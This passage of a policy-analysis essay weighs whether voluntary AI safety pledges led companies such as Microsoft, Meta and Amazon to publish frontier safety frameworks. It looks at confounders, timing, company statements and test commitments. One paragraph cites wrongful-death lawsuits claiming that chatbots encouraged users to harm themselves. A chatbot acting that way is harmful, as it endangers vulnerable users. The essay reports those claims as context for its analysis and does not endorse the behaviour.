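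The main problem is that the table has only two non-signatories, so the result depends heavily on which companies a researcher includes. Adding Writer and AI21 Labs, which never signed and don't appear on METR's list of published frameworks, would cut the original odds from one in six to one in 22. But both are much smaller than the leading developers and had less reason to write a policy on catastrophic risks.

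### What else could explain the difference

The most obvious confounder is how much a company already cared about safety, which affects both whether it signs and how it behaves. At Seoul, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the pledge as a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like OpenAI's existing framework, according to The Media Leader's *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*. OpenAI apparently expected the pledge to change other companies more than itself. Magic seems to have published its policy before it signed, so the policy may have led to the signature.

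The three companies with frameworks before Seoul are also the only ones of the nine that had answered the G7 questionnaire. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, though they are also based in G7 countries. We would expect this pattern if some companies are more willing to volunteer than others.

In the nine-company table, nationality matches which companies have frameworks even more closely than signing does. All five companies with frameworks belong to American groups, and the other four are Chinese or French. If nationality made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 126 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because it is easy to find a neat pattern after looking at the data. METR's longer list also includes frameworks from companies in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

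But the gap is still large on the longer list, where nine of the 11 American signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, compared with three of the other nine. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. The same promise therefore seems to have had much less effect in some places than in others.

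The Frontier Model Forum's members and the July 2023 signatories both had high White House scores, but they are nearly the same companies. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average.

Adjusting for Forum membership would help compare similar companies, but it could also remove part of the pledge's real effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the Forum published technical reports partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, and joining a forum was itself one of the White House promises. Signing may therefore have led a company to join, and the Forum may then have helped it comply. This is possible for Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months after signing, but less likely for the four founders.

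By 2026 companies also had legal reasons to do much of what they had promised. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in American and European law. It also describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits, including claims that chatbots from OpenAI and Google encouraged users to harm themselves. If either company now tests more carefully how its models respond to suicidal users, fear of lawsuits would explain the change at least as well as a promise made in 2023.

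Legal pressure doesn't always lead to publication. Mistral signed the European code of practice but has not published a framework. The code doesn't require full publication, so Mistral may have one that it hasn't made public.

Customer demand can lead companies to take the same steps as a pledge would. For example, every White House signatory described its model's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

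### Before and after Seoul

Three companies published frameworks in the eight months before the Seoul summit. At that pace, about three or four more would have appeared by March 2025. METR (2025) found nine more, most of them published around the February deadline. This jump is the best statistical evidence that the pledge had an effect. Without the pledge, it is hard to see why so many companies would have finished at the same time, and neither California nor New York had yet passed its law.

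The pledge may have affected when companies published frameworks more than whether they did. METR's count had not risen by December 2025. At the pre-pledge pace, five to seven more frameworks would have appeared by then, compared with the nine that did. The deadline may therefore have led companies to finish policies they would have written within a year anyway. That would still be useful, because frontier models can improve a great deal in a year.

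This estimate is rough because the earlier pace is based on only three companies. They were probably the most eager to write frameworks, so the pace might well have slowed without the Seoul pledge. Companies also had encouragement besides the pledge in 2024. The European Union was drafting its code of practice, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework.

### When companies cite a pledge

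Three companies that published around the deadline referred to Seoul in their own documents. The strongest statement is in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Meta (2025) mentioned the pledge when it announced its framework, and Amazon did so in the framework itself. Their wording differs in how much credit it gives the pledge:

| Company | What it wrote about the Seoul pledge | What this implies |
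|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The framework "has its genesis in" the commitments | The pledge led to the framework |
| Meta | It was sharing the framework "in line with the commitment we made" | Publishing the framework kept a promise |
| Amazon | The framework is "consistent with" its endorsement | The framework and the pledge agree |

Microsoft's statement is good evidence because it concerns the document's origin, not just whether it complies. The company also credits the pledge only with prompting the first version. On its account, the law prompted the revision. The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the new version followed the European code and the laws in California and New York. Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the dangers it tracks, and aligned the framework's scope and update schedule with regulation.

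But the Seoul pledge may only have led Microsoft to combine and publish things it was already doing. In its answer to the British government's request before Bletchley, Microsoft (2023) said it had already "put in place" a range of policies for developing more capable systems responsibly. Even the additions of 2026 commit Microsoft to less than they appear to, because it sets no thresholds for manipulation or loss of control and says it is still studying how to test for them.

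It is unclear from Amazon's statements whether the pledge changed its plans. At the time of the Seoul summit, Amazon said the commitments in many ways represented "the culmination of a multi-year effort" (AWSInsider, 2024). This could mean that the commitments described what Amazon already did, though it published its framework only around the deadline nine months later. At Seoul, Amazon had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't reduce enough, but in the framework it promised only not to deploy one.

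Meta's references to the Seoul pledge became less prominent. The scope section of its 2025 framework cited the pledge and said Meta would "stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk. The same section of Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mentions neither the pledge nor stopping development, and instead refers readers to a table of measures. The law may have replaced the pledge as the standard Meta had in mind, but the missing reference is weak evidence of this, because a pledge can influence a company that doesn't cite it.

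Amazon has also cited its promises when deciding whether to release a model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested the company's most capable model for help with weapons, hacking and automated AI research, using automated tests, expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model helped people. They concluded that it was safe to release in line with the commitments Amazon had made for the 2025 Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul.

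This is closer to evidence of changed behaviour, because Amazon applied the framework to a real product. But the model passed, and as far as the paper shows, the pledge didn't stop or delay it. Amazon might have run similar tests without the framework, since it had promised in 2023 to red-team its models for several of the same dangers. Comparing these tests with those it ran on earlier models would help show what the framework added.

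Accounts from people inside the companies could provide better evidence, but only if they concern the Seoul pledge. Amodei's description of teams hiring faster to meet a safety deadline, for example, is about Anthropic's own policy, which it adopted before Seoul. For the companies that published later, the most useful record would be a work plan from before May 2024. If Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had nobody writing a framework then but had assigned people to it by June, the case that the pledge prompted their frameworks would be much stronger.

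### Do deadlines and details help?

Comparing different promises that the same companies made in the same pledge reduces the problem of confounders. According to METR's comparison, of the nine companies that published frameworks after Seoul, only six set the capability thresholds they had also promised, and only five said when they would halt development. A company's general attitude to safety can't explain why it kept one promise and not another.

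The most likely explanation is that anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by February 2025, but they had to read it closely to find out whether it contained real thresholds. However, publishing a document is also much easier than agreeing to stop work on a valuable model, so companies might have published first even if every part of the pledge had been equally specific and easy to check.

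Specific details alone don't seem to be enough to get companies to run a test. The White House text said companies should test for self-replication, yet Transformer reported a year later that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do so. Meta said it assessed whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a first step towards self-replication. That is a reasonable partial answer, but it isn't the test in the text. The commitment set no deadline for running the test or reporting the result.

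The promise to reward people who found flaws was vaguer, and its effect is even harder to see. OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models, according to Transformer, while Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. These programmes might have been even narrower without the pledge, but there is little sign that it led the companies to pay for reports of the problems most specific to AI.

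We should expect dated, specific promises to look more effective partly because their effects are easier to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what companies would do or to tell whether they had kept their word. If the White House pledge led a company to spend an extra month red-teaming a model, outsiders would probably never know. The lack of a visible effect is therefore only weak evidence that the general promises achieved nothing, but it also leaves their supporters with little evidence that they worked.
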